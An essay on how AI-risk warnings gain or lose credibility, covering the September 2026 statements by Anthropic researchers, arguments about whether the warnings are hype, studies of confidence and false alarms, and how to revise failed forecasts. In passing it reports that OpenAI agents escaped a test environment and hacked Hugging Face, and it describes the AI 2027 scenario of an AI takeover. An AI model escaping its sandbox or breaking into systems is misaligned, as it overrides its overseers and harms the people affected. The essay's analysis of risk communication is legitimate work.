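AI scientists came fairly close to the others on competence but did much worse on trustworthiness and values. The public seems to doubt their honesty and goodwill more than their skill. Judging by an older study, that is unusual for scientists. *Who Believes in the Storybook Image of the Scientist?* (Veldkamp, Hartgerink and colleagues, 2016) found that Americans credited scientists with considerably more objectivity and integrity than other highly educated people.

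People may still believe an AI scientist who warns them. Many Americans already thought the work could go wrong, since AI scientists got their lowest score on unintended consequences. A researcher who says "what we are building is dangerous" confirms that suspicion, and may seem more honest than colleagues who deny it. The survey doesn't show whether people see such researchers this way, because its questions were about AI scientists as a group, not those who speak out.

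Liberals and conservatives differed less in their opinions of AI scientists than in their opinions of climate scientists or scientists in general. Across all 13 statements, liberals rated climate scientists 1.32 points higher than conservatives did, and scientists in general 0.85 points higher. For AI scientists, the gap was 0.28 points in 2025. Someone warning about AI could therefore expect a less politically divided audience than a climate scientist could, at least in early 2025.

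Scientists who campaign for a policy often fear losing credibility. *Advocacy*, a study based on interviews with 47 climate scientists, cites evidence that they can usually support widely accepted measures, such as cutting carbon dioxide emissions, without losing credibility, but that they did lose it over some more specific proposals. An AI researcher who asks for safety tests may therefore risk less than one who asks for a halt.

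### The warnings of September 2026

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, explaining why in a series of posts on X. He was 27 and had spent about three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us* covers the posts and the interviews that followed at length. Coxon accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" by racing to build self-improving superintelligence. He wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that executives who sounded measured in the press were frightened in private. Anticipating an objection, he added that this was "not a marketing stunt".

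Within hours, Evan Hubinger, who still led alignment research at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right and put the risk at more than 10% within the next decade. He added that current models were not an extinction threat and that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. LBC's *'They're gambling with our lives'* (2026) shows that another Anthropic researcher, Samuel Marks, joined in, stressing that he was writing in a personal capacity. According to TechCentral.ie's *So, we're back to 'AI killing us all'*, Marks wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause extinction "or similarly bad outcomes", possibly in the next few years, and that senior staff tended to be the most concerned.

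VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, note that OpenAI's leaders, including chief executive Sam Altman, had given a similar warning only days before these posts, describing AI as speeding into a scary, uncontrollable phase.

On September 9, Geoffrey Hinton was asked on the BBC programme *Newsnight* about Hubinger's figure. Hinton won a Nobel prize for his work on AI and left Google in 2023 to speak more freely about the dangers of AI. Prospect reports that he called the estimate "not unreasonable" and that the presenter replied, "Wow. Oh my god." Hinton was saying that a sensible person could hold this view, which is a weaker claim than saying the number is right.

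Coxon's interviews were in some ways more careful than his posts and in other ways bolder. He told CNN's Anderson Cooper that there was no risk of extinction "right now", because current models could at worst hack into things and damage infrastructure. He told The Wall Street Journal that events could be out of control by the end of 2027. In WIRED he described the next year or two as "crunch time for humanity", a phrase he attributed to his former colleagues. He then told the BBC that there was "a strong chance" of humanity ending in the near term if companies did not slow down soon. The News International's *AI staff are 'genuinely frightened,' ex-Anthropic researcher says* (2026) covered that interview on September 13. The conditional forecast he gave the BBC was his own, whereas his posts had reported what other people thought could happen.

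The heads of the companies did not contradict their staff. On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a 3,800-word essay saying that the industry must improve AI models more slowly. Altman and Elon Musk quickly agreed, according to The Straits Times' *Inside the snowballing conversations at AI companies about a doomsday*, which carries New York Times reporting. Politicians called for hearings and pauses, and by the end of the month they had "fallen over each other" to propose laws, in the words of the Los Angeles Times' *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (2026).

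### What each person said and what the headlines said

The Daily Beast's *AI Insiders Issue Terrifying Warning to All Humanity* opens by reporting that three Anthropic researchers had warned that AI could wipe out humanity by 2030. Only Coxon had mentioned the end of the decade, and Marks's "next few years" also covered outcomes short of extinction. The article then quotes all three men more or less accurately, so a reader who read past the first sentence could have noticed the difference.

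Hindustan Times' *Anthropic researcher quits over 'out of control' AI fears* attributes the words "AI could kill us all by end of decade" to Coxon in its headline. He wrote them, but as a description of what AI developers believe. This matters because he is better placed to know what his colleagues believe than to predict what will happen to humanity.

A retelling can also make the speaker seem more senior. The headline of *Anthropic-chefen*, a Swedish news article in Dagens PS, translates as "The Anthropic boss: ten per cent risk that AI wipes out humanity". "Chefen" can refer to any manager, but many readers will picture the head of the company instead of a research lead who gave a personal opinion. The headline also changes "more than 10%" to "ten per cent". The article itself, however, tells readers to treat the figure as a personal guess.

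Coxon left out context too. He said that the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July had acted "entirely of their own accord", but did not mention that OpenAI was running a hacking test at the time.

### Replies from sceptics

Two days after the resignation, Gary Marcus defended Coxon against critics who had spread false claims about how long he had worked at Anthropic, described him as a junior employee and accused him, without real evidence, of being a Democratic operative. But Marcus also rejected the forecast. He argued that even if machines became superintelligent and wanted to take over, someone would still have to explain how this would lead to everyone's death, and he had never seen anyone do so convincingly.

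Gary Marcus objected to claims about extinction, but he agreed that AI is dangerous. In *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths*, Moriarty (2026) reports that Marcus warned on Fox Business in October that AI will cause deaths and that letting companies police themselves was not enough.

Michael Vermeer, who studies the security risks of new technologies at the research organisation RAND, told readers to treat extinction forecasts as "prophecies", because each one rests on assumptions that nobody can test. He and his colleagues had examined how AI might cause extinction through nuclear weapons, pathogens or deliberate changes to the climate. They could not rule it out, but found that anyone attempting it would have to overcome major obstacles. In *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*, Hall (2026) reports a similar view among security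 experts, who thought the recorded incidents justified tighter oversight but not panic.

Some people inside the industry were openly amused. Mesazhi's *Jo të gjithë punonjësit e AI-së besojnë se inteligjenca artificiale mund të*, an Albanian summary of a BBC report, says that some current and former employees of OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind answered the BBC with "Lol" and "Haaaaaa". A former OpenAI employee who knew Coxon, and whom the summary does not name, thought his fears were exaggerated because they lacked detail and evidence. Colin Fraser, a data scientist at Meta, said there was no real evidence that AI models would inevitably pursue goals that lead to human deaths. Rishub Jain, who spent seven years at DeepMind and now runs an AI safety company, said people mocked the idea partly because the field had discussed it for years. He still wanted protection against more immediate dangers,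 such as hackers getting around a model's safeguards.

These replies show that Coxon's phrase "the people building AI" was too broad. "Many of the people building AI" would have been safer. But neither a handful of sceptics nor Coxon, Hubinger and Marks can show how common their own view is.

Philip Ball's criticism in Prospect is about who counts as an expert. He argues that the AI industry has spent years presenting its founders as brilliant men whose inventions nobody else can understand, so journalists assume that the people who make the technology know best what it will do. Ball thinks the argument over probabilities overlooks this. He also suspects that the industry has come to believe its own story, so his criticism does not depend on anyone lying.

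### The charge that extinction talk sells the product

Many critics say that the warnings are advertising. Both OpenAI and Anthropic were planning to sell shares to the public, and investors will pay more for a company whose product seems immensely powerful. Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who advises the United Nations on AI, told the BBC that the posts shocked her but that some of this might be publicity ahead of the share sales.

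Serazio (2026), in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, argues that the warnings help to sell AI whether or not the people giving them intend to. His reasoning is that AI costs so much to build that its makers must persuade nearly everyone to use it, and nothing sounds more capable than a technology that could end civilization. He jokes that such a technology can surely handle some work emails.

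Critics use the word "criti-hype" for exaggerated criticism that makes a technology look powerful. In *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, an article for the British anti-AI campaign Pull the Plug, Jones (2026) applies it to Coxon and Hubinger. Jones believes that AI could help to build biological weapons or attack critical infrastructure, but he complains that people who have heard too many inflated claims from the industry can no longer tell a real danger from an attempt to sell shares. He adds that when AI companies ask for regulation, the public starts to suspect them of wanting rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow.

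Marcus makes the strongest claim about money. He says investors put in billions more each time someone shouts that AI will kill everyone, and that a decade of such warnings has made the leading companies richer and more powerful. Investment grew over that decade, but so did the abilities of AI systems and the demand for them, and Marcus doesn't separate the effect of the warnings from the effects of these other changes.

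Big Technology answers that if the warnings are marketing, they are a "massive failure". AI companies need fast growth to justify their valuations. AI is already unpopular in the US, and the September warnings gave politicians a reason to demand pauses that would slow the companies and could hurt their share sales. An advertiser would not normally choose a message that encourages the government to restrict the product.

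The content of the warnings supports this answer. Hubinger said that his own employer had no plan for controlling the technology it was trying to build, which makes little sense as a message to customers. Coxon proposed costly measures, including a temporary ban on improving what models can do. Kanchwala (2026) reports in *'It Could Kill Us All By The End Of The Decade'* that Coxon also wanted safety decisions taken out of the companies' internal discussions.

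The answer works better for staff than for the companies. A researcher can damage the employer's prospects and still do well personally, and Big Technology itself notes that people who speak out against AI companies can expect podcast appearances, book deals and jobs with campaign groups. Jones also suspects that a company might welcome some forms of regulation. And the political reaction in September can't reveal what anyone intended, because a publicity campaign can backfire.

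### Evidence that could settle the question of motive

Private remarks are the best available evidence of sincerity, because people have little reason to advertise to their own colleagues. The New York Times saw messages from an internal Anthropic chat after Coxon resigned. "It's what we've all been saying," one employee wrote, and another wrote that Coxon "took the group chat public". A dozen employees of several AI companies described similar conversations, and six people told the paper that some staff were urging executives to pause development. These accounts suggest that the warnings were not purely a performance, since in that case the private messages should have been calmer than the public ones. But they also fit Ball's suspicion that the industry believes its own story.

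Coxon also gave up his Anthropic shares by leaving early. He told Axios that he left after four months, and employees must stay for six before they own any of their shares, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*. He therefore had nothing to gain from a rise in Anthropic's value. A suspicious listener could still ask whether he had kept any stake in OpenAI, where he had worked for more than two years. In the same interview he said that he feared what the pressure to win would lead to later, but that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors. This admission looks honest because it weakened his case against the company.

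AI companies continue to build machines that they say might kill everyone. People often take this as proof that the companies don't believe their own warnings, but it is only weak evidence of insincerity. NDTV's *"AI Could Kill All Humans", Then Why Race To Build It* gives three reasons why a sincere person might carry on: the benefits may seem worth the risk, researchers may need to build dangerous systems to learn how to make them safe, and each company may think that a less careful rival would otherwise build one first.

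Avoiding oversight is better evidence, since a company that fears its own product should want others to check it. TechCentral.ie reports that Altman, Musk and other technology leaders had recently attended a meeting of G20 ministers where the US government promoted a hands-off approach to regulation. The Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the UK's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced systems, and Dagens PS adds that Anthropic declined to comment. A company would show that it meant its warnings if it supported a binding rule that hurt its business more than its competitors', or let outsiders delay a profitable release.

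None of this evidence addresses Serazio's version of the charge, which is about effects. Coxon could be completely sincere and still help Anthropic sell its products. To test whether he does, researchers could show business buyers the same description of an AI product, add an extinction warning from the company's own scientist for a random half, and then ask everyone whether they would buy the product and whether they want stricter regulation. The warning might well increase both willingness to buy and support for regulation, in which case Serazio would be right about sales and Big Technology would be right about the political risk.

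Based on the evidence so far, many people at these companies probably mean what they say. Listeners who accept this still have to decide whether those people are right.

### Company heads and a documented incident

Campaigners have begun to test which authorities persuade people. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of focus groups that the research firm Engagious ran with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. Participants listened to a script arguing for government safeguards on AI and turned a dial to show how they felt about it from moment to moment.

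In the first round, on July 28 and 29, the script told participants to worry about catastrophic risks because Musk, Altman and Amodei, who run AI companies, had warned about them. Liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not. For the second round, on August 13 and 20, Engagious replaced the references to the three men with an account of how OpenAI's agents left their test environment and hacked Hugging Face. Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Engagious reports a "sizable persuasive effect" and says that dangers which had sounded like conjecture in July now seemed real.

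A documented incident is harder to dismiss than a speaker's opinion. People who distrust Altman can dismiss his opinion about the future for that reason, but they would need a different reason to dismiss a break-in that both his company and independent investigators have described. The incident also counts against the company's interests, so describing it is less likely to look like boasting, although a very determined critic could still take it as a display of power.

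But Engagious made other changes between the two rounds. The second script acknowledged that AI risks sound like science fiction or Hollywood, and participants responded by mentioning films such as *2001: A Space Odyssey* and *The Terminator*. Engagious also replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber, which had done badly, with the claim that it is dehumanizing, which did better. Either change could have made participants more receptive. The groups were small, and Engagious doesn't report how many people took part or how large the effect was. A proper test would randomly assign people to scripts that differed only in the passage about the company heads or the incident.

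Musk, Altman and Amodei are rich and famous businessmen, and people may well judge them differently from scientists. That could explain why liberals and conservatives differed here, even though Annenberg found that politics had little to do with opinions of AI scientists. The three men also have different political reputations, and the script named them together, so nobody can tell which of them put conservatives off.

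Participants in the first round supported all six proposed policies, including mandatory incident reporting and an emergency "kill switch", whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Advocates who only want support for such measures may therefore not need to establish anyone's authority to predict extinction. Conservatives were more willing to accept specific measures than "more regulation" in general. Some liberals doubted that the government would enforce the rules competently, and one woman asked who would oversee the regulators.

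Annenberg's figures date from nineteen months before Coxon resigned, and the Engagious groups also met before his posts, so neither can show how the September warnings affected trust. A poll that measures only how worried people are about AI can't show this either. A more useful poll would have respondents separately rate the competence, honesty and goodwill of academics, company heads, current employees and those who have resigned.

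## When a confident prediction fails

Listeners who can't check a forecast about AI often judge it by how sure the speaker sounds, a habit psychologists call the confidence heuristic. The habit is reasonable because people who know a subject well are usually surer of what they say about it. It also gives an unqualified warning an early advantage. Experiments on witnesses and advisers suggest when that advantage lasts and when it becomes a disadvantage.

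### Witnesses and advisers who turn out to be wrong

Jarrett (2007), in *Courtroom confidence backfires when a witness makes an error*, describes two experiments by the psychologist Elizabeth Tenney and colleagues. In the first, 48 students read one of four versions of a court transcript about a campus theft. The key witness was either absolutely sure or admitted uncertainty, and in half of the versions was wrong by an hour and a half about when the thief left. Students found the sure witness more credible when there was no error, but the uncertain one more credible when there was.

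In the second experiment of *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (2007), 103 people read conflicting accounts of a car accident from a confident witness and an uncertain one. They believed the confident witness more until they learned that both had made an unrelated mistake about what they were doing earlier that day. They then believed the uncertain witness more. The paper concludes that people judge a source's calibration, the match between stated confidence and how often the speaker turns out to be right. By the same logic, an AI advocate who is confidently wrong about a minor matter, such as when a company will release a product, could also lose credibility when warning about extinction.

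Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), in *Cheap talk and credibility*, tested advice with money at stake. They asked 184 people, mostly students, to guess strangers' weights from head-and-shoulders photographs for a chance at a $100 prize. After each guess, a fictional adviser who had supposedly seen a full-length picture suggested a weight, and participants could change their answer. Some advisers said they were about 95% sure and others about 30%. For the first five photographs, the adviser was either right every time or wrong every time, and participants learned the true weight after each one. They later rated their adviser's credibility out of 5:

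| Adviser | Right every time | Wrong every time |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | 4.00 | 2.23 |
| Cautious | 3.67 | 2.84 |

Confidence made accurate advisers slightly more credible and reduced the credibility of inaccurate ones by about twice as much. How far people moved their guesses towards the advice depended mainly on whether the adviser had been right, and confidence had no clear effect on it.

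A second study, with 377 people, varied how easily participants could find out whether the adviser was right. Those who got no feedback moved, on average, 93% of the way towards a confident adviser's figure and 60% of the way towards a cautious one's. They also found the confident adviser more credible, however bad the advice was. Another group could get feedback by giving up one lottery ticket per photograph. Confidence made people in this group less likely to check, as only 35% of those with a confident adviser ever did so, compared with 53% of those with a cautious one.

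A forecast of extinction is most like the condition without feedback, because nobody will learn this year whether "superintelligent AI will kill everyone" is true. If it is true, nobody will survive to credit the speaker. An unqualified claim with no date may therefore keep its advantage for a long time. The penalty falls on unqualified claims that an audience can check, such as predictions about what AI will be able to do by next summer.

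### Why confidence makes a mistake more costly

*Confidence as an expression of commitment* (Vullioud, Clément and colleagues, 2017) explains the penalty by treating confidence as a kind of guarantee. Speakers who claim to be certain risk their reputation if the message is wrong, which gives listeners a reason to accept it. In three experiments, participants received the same advice from a confident person and an unconfident one and were more likely to follow the confident one. Once the advice proved bad, they trusted the unconfident person more. In two of the team's experiments, other participants had followed an adviser because of the adviser's competence, and that adviser lost less trust after the same failure. An AI researcher whom people believe because of her knowledge may therefore recover from a bad forecast more easily than a campaigner whom people believe because he sounds certain.

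A confident source who turns out to be wrong can regain much of their credibility if they had good evidence. In *Speaker trustworthiness* (Pozzi and Mazzarella, 2023), 108 people read statements from two witnesses to a car accident, one of whom was confident about who the passenger was. At first 63% believed the confident witness over the other. After learning that both had identified the wrong man, only 22% did. Then they learned that the passenger had an identical twin who was also friends with the driver, and the share returned to 63%. The confident witness's credibility score also recovered almost completely. The study repeated an experiment by MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney, who had concluded that credibility depends on whether a source was justified in believing what they said.

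Confident speakers can lose credibility even when they are right, if their evidence turns out to be poor. In a second experiment, with 109 people, both witnesses identified the right man, and 74% of participants believed the confident one. After video showed that neither witness could have seen the passenger's face, the share who believed him fell to 49%. An AI forecaster whose prediction fails can point to the reasoning behind it only if they published that reasoning along with the conclusion.

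Some speakers escape the penalty for a failed prediction because their confidence isn't clearly tied to a specific claim. Tenney, Meikle and colleagues (2019), in *Is Overconfidence a Social Liability?*, compared people who stated their confidence in words with people who showed it through their manner, such as tone of voice or posture. After a poor performance, people who had stated their confidence were viewed less favorably than cautious people. Those who had only shown it through their manner were still viewed more favorably than cautious people, unless their manner was clearly tied to a claim that observers could prove false. Speakers may therefore risk less damage to their reputations by sounding grave than by predicting that something will happen by a particular year.

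### How much trust one failure should cost

An invented example shows how much a listener should lower their trust in a source after a failed prediction. Suppose the listener is 50% sure that the source is reliable. Unqualified predictions from reliable sources come true 90% of the time, and those from unreliable sources 20% of the time.

If 200 such sources, half of them reliable, each make one flat prediction, the prediction might fail for 10 of the reliable sources and 80 of the unreliable ones. Only 10 of the 90 sources whose predictions failed are reliable, so a failed prediction should lower the listener's confidence that a source is reliable from 50% to about 11%.

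Suppose instead that each source says "there is a 10% chance". When reliable sources say this, the event happens 10% of the time. Unreliable sources exaggerate, so when they say it, the event happens only 1% of the time. The event then doesn't happen for 90 of 100 reliable sources and 99 of 100 unreliable ones. Of these 189 sources, 90 are reliable, so the listener's confidence that the source is reliable falls only from 50% to about 48%.

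In general, using Bayes' rule:

confidence after the outcome = (P × R) / (P × R + (1 − P) × U)

P is the listener's starting confidence that the source is reliable, R is the probability of the outcome if the source is reliable, and U is the probability of the outcome if the source is unreliable. After the failed flat prediction, the listener's confidence that the source is reliable is (0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.8), or 0.11.

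The speaker who says "10%" keeps nearly all of the listener's trust, and deserves to, because that speaker expected the event not to happen. But the speaker also keeps it partly because one outcome hardly tests a 10% forecast. Even if the unreliable sources' "10%" events never happened, a single non-event would lower the listener's confidence in the speaker only to 47%. With the original figures, it would take 22 separate non-events to lower it as much as one failed flat prediction does. An alarmist who always says "10%" could therefore exaggerate for years before the record showed it.

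An advocate who wants people to trust their estimate of extinction risk could publish probabilities for twenty developments in the coming year, such as new laws, security incidents and test results, and score them afterwards. Good calibration on these would be some reason to take the extinction estimate seriously, though someone who is good at predicting next year's AI systems may still be bad at predicting whether those systems will kill anyone.

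### Tornado warnings and the false-alarm effect

Weather services have the longest experience with false alarms. The false-alarm effect is a fall in trust or response after a warning that was not followed by the event. Tornado warnings are useful for studying this effect because about three out of four in the United States are false alarms. An area's false-alarm ratio is the number of false alarms divided by the total number of warnings.

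*False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004. Tornadoes in areas with a higher false-alarm ratio killed and injured more people, other things being equal. An increase of one standard deviation in the ratio raised expected deaths by 12% to 29% and expected injuries by 14% to 32%. The evidence is indirect, because Simmons and Sutter counted casualties and did not observe whether people ignored the warnings.

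Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, asked people within a month of a severe weather event what they had done. Residents of counties with a higher false-alarm ratio were less likely to have taken protective action, with roughly 18% lower odds for each ten-point rise in the ratio. But about 65% of people rated the frequency of false alarms at 1 or 2 out of 10, when most areas had a ratio above 50%, and these impressions did not predict what people did. It is hard to see how people could respond to a ratio they don't perceive, and Trainor and colleagues urge significant caution about the result.

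Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, found no such effect. They surveyed 4,162 adults in the southeastern United States and matched them with their counties' records. Neither the actual false-alarm ratio nor the number of warnings predicted whether people took protective action. People who thought false alarms were more common were, if anything, more likely to take shelter. One possible reason for the conflict is that false alarms were very common across the region. The average ratio was about 87%, and about 30% of participants lived in counties where every recent warning had been false. With so few people living under accurate warnings, a difference was harder to detect.

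In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) varied the number of false alarms in an experiment. People decided night after night whether to salt a town's roads, using a temperature forecast and a computer's advice. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests*, the experiment had 354 participants and found a significant false-alarm effect of moderate size. Giving the probability of freezing made people more likely to trust the warnings and act on them. Lim and colleagues add that lowering the false-alarm ratio alone did not significantly improve compliance in the experiment, so stating the odds seems to have helped more than somewhat reducing false alarms.

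*Cry Wolf or Equivocate?* reports a similar result from an economic game in which players received forecasts and decided whether to take a protective "siren" action. Flat recommendations to act were less effective than probabilities because their false certainty made them more vulnerable to the false-alarm effect. Forecasts that combined a probability with a recommendation kept most of the benefits of both. Someone warning about AI risk can do the same by saying "I think the risk is about one in ten, and that is high enough to stop building these systems until someone can show they are safe."

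None of these forecasts closely resembles a warning of extinction. Residents of Alabama have seen real tornadoes, which gives them a reason to keep taking shelter after several false alarms. They also lose only a few minutes by doing so, whereas halting AI development would mean giving up far more. Both differences suggest that people would forgive false alarms about AI less readily. But few AI warnings have included a date that has already passed.

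People also mean different things by "false alarm". In Trainor and colleagues' survey, 41% described a reasonable warning of something that then didn't happen, and 35% described a warning that nobody should have given, sometimes because the forecasters had lied. A failed AI prediction will probably divide an audience in the same way. Publishing the reasoning behind the prediction would help show that it was an honest mistake.

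### Climate deadlines

Warnings of climate catastrophe are a closer parallel to warnings about AI risk than tornado warnings are. In *Apocalypse now?* (2021), David Rode and Paul Fischbeck collected 79 predictions of a climate apocalypse made since 1970. By the end of 2020, the dates in 48 of them had passed without the catastrophe. About 43% of the predictions gave no indication of uncertainty. Predictions made before and after 2000 both put the disaster a little over twenty years away on average.

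Rode and Fischbeck searched for extreme predictions, so their collection is a poor guide to how well climate scientists forecast. It also doesn't measure how much the failures reduced trust. But opponents of climate policy, including elected officials, quote such lists, and they rarely separate predictions by activists and celebrities from those by scientists.

### GPT-2 and the warning people remember

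In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a system that could continue a piece of text in fairly fluent English, but released only a small version. The company worried that people would use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others and automate spam. It called this an experiment and admitted that it wasn't sure the decision was right. The Guardian wrote in its headline that the text generator "may be too dangerous to release". OpenAI released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it reported no strong evidence of misuse so far.

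People who bring up GPT-2 today often say that OpenAI called the model too dangerous to release, then released it, and nothing happened. This version leaves out the original warning's many qualifications. In the worked example, the "10%" protected the speaker only because the listener remembered it. A qualification gives much less protection if people drop it when they repeat the warning, so writers should put it where others can't easily cut it, preferably in the same short sentence as the danger.

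OpenAI also didn't specify how much misuse, by when, would have justified its caution, so the apparent lack of misuse in the following months has several possible explanations. The delay may have given others time to prepare, the model may have been too weak to be worth misusing, or OpenAI may have exaggerated the danger. People later used more capable models for spam, phishing and fake news sites, so the worry about the technology has proved better founded than the worry about GPT-2 itself.

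### AI 2027 and its revised dates

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2027* in April 2025. In this detailed scenario, AI takes over programming in early 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of that year. In one of its two endings, AI wipes out humanity in 2030.

Many readers took the title of AI 2027 as a forecast. Daniel Kokotajlo and his co-authors regarded 2027 as a plausible year for the events in the scenario, but some of them expected the main steps to come later, and Kokotajlo's own median for human-level AI was 2028. A year can be the most likely one even if the event will probably happen after it, just as the most common age of marriage in a country can be lower than the median age. People remember the title, which is too short to explain this.

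The authors have been unusually open about how their forecast is doing. In early 2026 they graded its predictions for 2025 and found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, while most of the qualitative predictions were on track. At that pace, developments the scenario placed two years away would take about three. Kokotajlo had already begun to say "around 2030" in late 2025, and The Guardian reported in January 2026 that he had delayed his timeline for AI's possible destruction of humanity. In April 2026 he and his colleagues moved their estimates earlier again.

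Forecasters who move their dates both earlier and later are probably following the evidence, since someone who was only protecting a failed prediction would keep pushing the date back. The *AI 2027* forecasters graded their own predictions, which is a weakness, but they published the originals in enough detail for others to grade them differently. 2027 has not arrived, so the scenario hasn't failed yet. If 2027 ends without superintelligence, critics will say *AI 2027* was wrong, and a footnote about medians will persuade few of them. The "by 2030" claims of September 2026 carry the same risk, with much less published reasoning behind them.

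### Reassurances can fail too

People who say that AI is safe, or that it will never do a particular thing, are also making predictions. In early 2022 Yann LeCun said that a system trained only on text, even a "GPT-5000", would never learn that an object resting on a table moves with the table when someone pushes it. Within about a year, chatbots were answering such questions correctly. He could fairly reply that a correct answer isn't the same as understanding the physical world, but an advocate who said "never" about a danger and then redefined it would get little sympathy.

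Numeric forecasts have also underestimated progress. The superforecasters who rated extinction from AI very unlikely in 2022 also gave a 2.3% chance that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI experts in the same tournament gave 8.6%. Systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached that standard in July 2025.

A low probability estimate counts much more heavily against its source if the event happens than if it doesn't. Suppose that events rated at 2% happen 2% of the time when the source is reliable, but 20% of the time when the source is unreliable because it is too complacent. If a listener is 50% confident that a source is reliable, and an event it rated at 2% happens, that confidence should fall to about 9%. One surprise can therefore reduce trust in a source as much after a reassuring estimate as after a flat prediction.

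This should make people trust the superforecasters less on the speed of AI progress. It is weaker evidence against their extinction estimate, which also depends on whether a powerful system would try to kill people and whether it could. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, found no clear link between participants' accuracy on short-term questions and their estimates of long-term risks.

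Unqualified reassurances have an advantage over unqualified warnings. The players in *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?* responded better to unequivocal advice when it told them to carry on as normal. A reassurance about extinction also appears to come true every year, although that proves little. If humanity survives 2030, Marcus's headline that AI won't kill everyone by then will have been right, but people who put the risk at 10% also expected survival. Missed dangers can still lower trust when they become visible. Lim and colleagues cite research by Ripberger and others, who found that tornadoes that struck without warning lowered trust in the National Weather Service, as false alarms did.

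### Was the prediction wrong, or did the warning work?

A warning about AI risk is meant to change what happens, so it is harder to check afterwards than a tornado warning, which can't stop the tornado. If governments act on the AI warning and no disaster follows, the advocate will say the action worked and critics will say there was never any danger.

People still argue in this way about the year 2000 computer bug. Companies and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars fixing software that stored years as two digits, and very little went wrong on January 1, 2000. Engineers found and repaired many real faults, which supports the view that the warning worked. But some countries that did much less also had few serious problems, which suggests that the more extreme warnings were exaggerated, even if the repairs prevented some serious failures.

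Climate scientists handle this problem better, because they state the emissions they assume in their projections. Zeke Hausfather and colleagues checked 17 projections of global temperature published between 1970 and 2007. Ten were consistent with what happened, and the number rose to 14 when the researchers allowed for differences between the assumed and actual levels of emissions and other influences. James Hansen's well-known 1988 projection was too high partly because he assumed continued growth in gases that the Montreal Protocol, an international treaty, then restricted. Anyone can see from his published assumptions that his error was largely about what governments would do.

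An AI warning can include its assumptions in the same way. For example: "If no major government requires independent safety tests for the most powerful AI systems by the end of 2028, an attack carried out with AI will kill at least 1,000 people by the end of 2031." The result then depends on two things that people can observe:

| | An attack kills 1,000 people | No such attack |
|---|---|---|
| No government required tests | The warning came true | The warning failed |
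| A government required tests | The tests did not prevent it | The forecast was not tested |

An advocate may be tempted to use the bottom right cell to excuse any failed prediction. To prevent this, the warning should define the action narrowly enough that a voluntary pledge or a press conference doesn't count. It should also name signs that would distinguish a disaster that was averted from one that was never coming. If the tests worked, there should be records of dangerous systems that failed them and of companies that fixed the problem or cancelled the release. If every system passes easily and countries without tests have no trouble either, the danger was probably smaller than the advocate thought.

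The example is unqualified apart from its condition and dates, so an advocate who isn't sure of it should add a probability, such as "I'd put it at one in four".

### Revising or retracting a claim

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, because it was "completely obvious" that AI would outperform them within five years. Hospitals still employ radiologists, and many places have a shortage of them. In 2025 Hinton told The New York Times that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

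This is better than silence, since Hinton admitted a specific error. But the claim he kept, "not the direction", has no date, so nobody can check it, and his explanation that he meant only images came nine years late. Tenney and colleagues' experiments suggest that people find it hard to distance themselves from confidence they have put into words. Hinton's original remark is on video, so anyone can compare it with what he now says he meant.

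A revision that gives the audience more to work with would include:

1. The original claim, word for word, with its date.
2. A plain statement of which part was wrong.
3. The new estimate, with a new date if the claim needs one.
4. The evidence that changed the speaker's mind, and what the original estimate rested on.
5. Whether the change affects the speaker's larger warning.

An advocate might write: "In March 2025 I said that AI would do nearly all programming by the end of 2026. I was wrong about the date. I now expect this by 2029, because AI systems still need more supervision on long projects than I thought they would. The delay gives us more time to prepare, so I've lowered my estimate of extinction risk from 20% to 15%." An advocate whose estimate hasn't changed should explain why the missed date makes no difference, because listeners may otherwise reasonably suspect that nothing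 could change the estimate.

It is better to revise a forecast as soon as the evidence changes than to wait for the predicted date to pass. The AI Futures Project did this, though it led to headlines about a delayed apocalypse. Someone who waits until January 2031 to explain that they never meant 2030 literally will find it much harder to convince people they are sincere.

A well-supported forecast that fails needs an explanation, as in the identical-twin case in Pozzi and Mazzarella's experiment, but a claim that never had good evidence should be retracted, even if events later seem to confirm it. For instance, an advocate who has told audiences that half of AI researchers expect extinction should say that the survey did not find this and give the correct figure. The correction should go to the people who heard the claim, through the same newsletter, channel or committee, because they won't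 see a note at the bottom of an old web page.

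## Speaking to legislators and officials

Many advocates who fear that AI will kill everyone talk to legislators about milder dangers, such as deepfakes or AI-assisted bioweapons, because they expect their real worry to sound absurd. In his 2025 essay for MIRI, Nate Soares calls this cowardice and argues that it fails to persuade, whether or not it is dishonest. Researchers could test that claim, but so far the evidence comes almost entirely from advocates describing their own meetings.

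### Soares's argument

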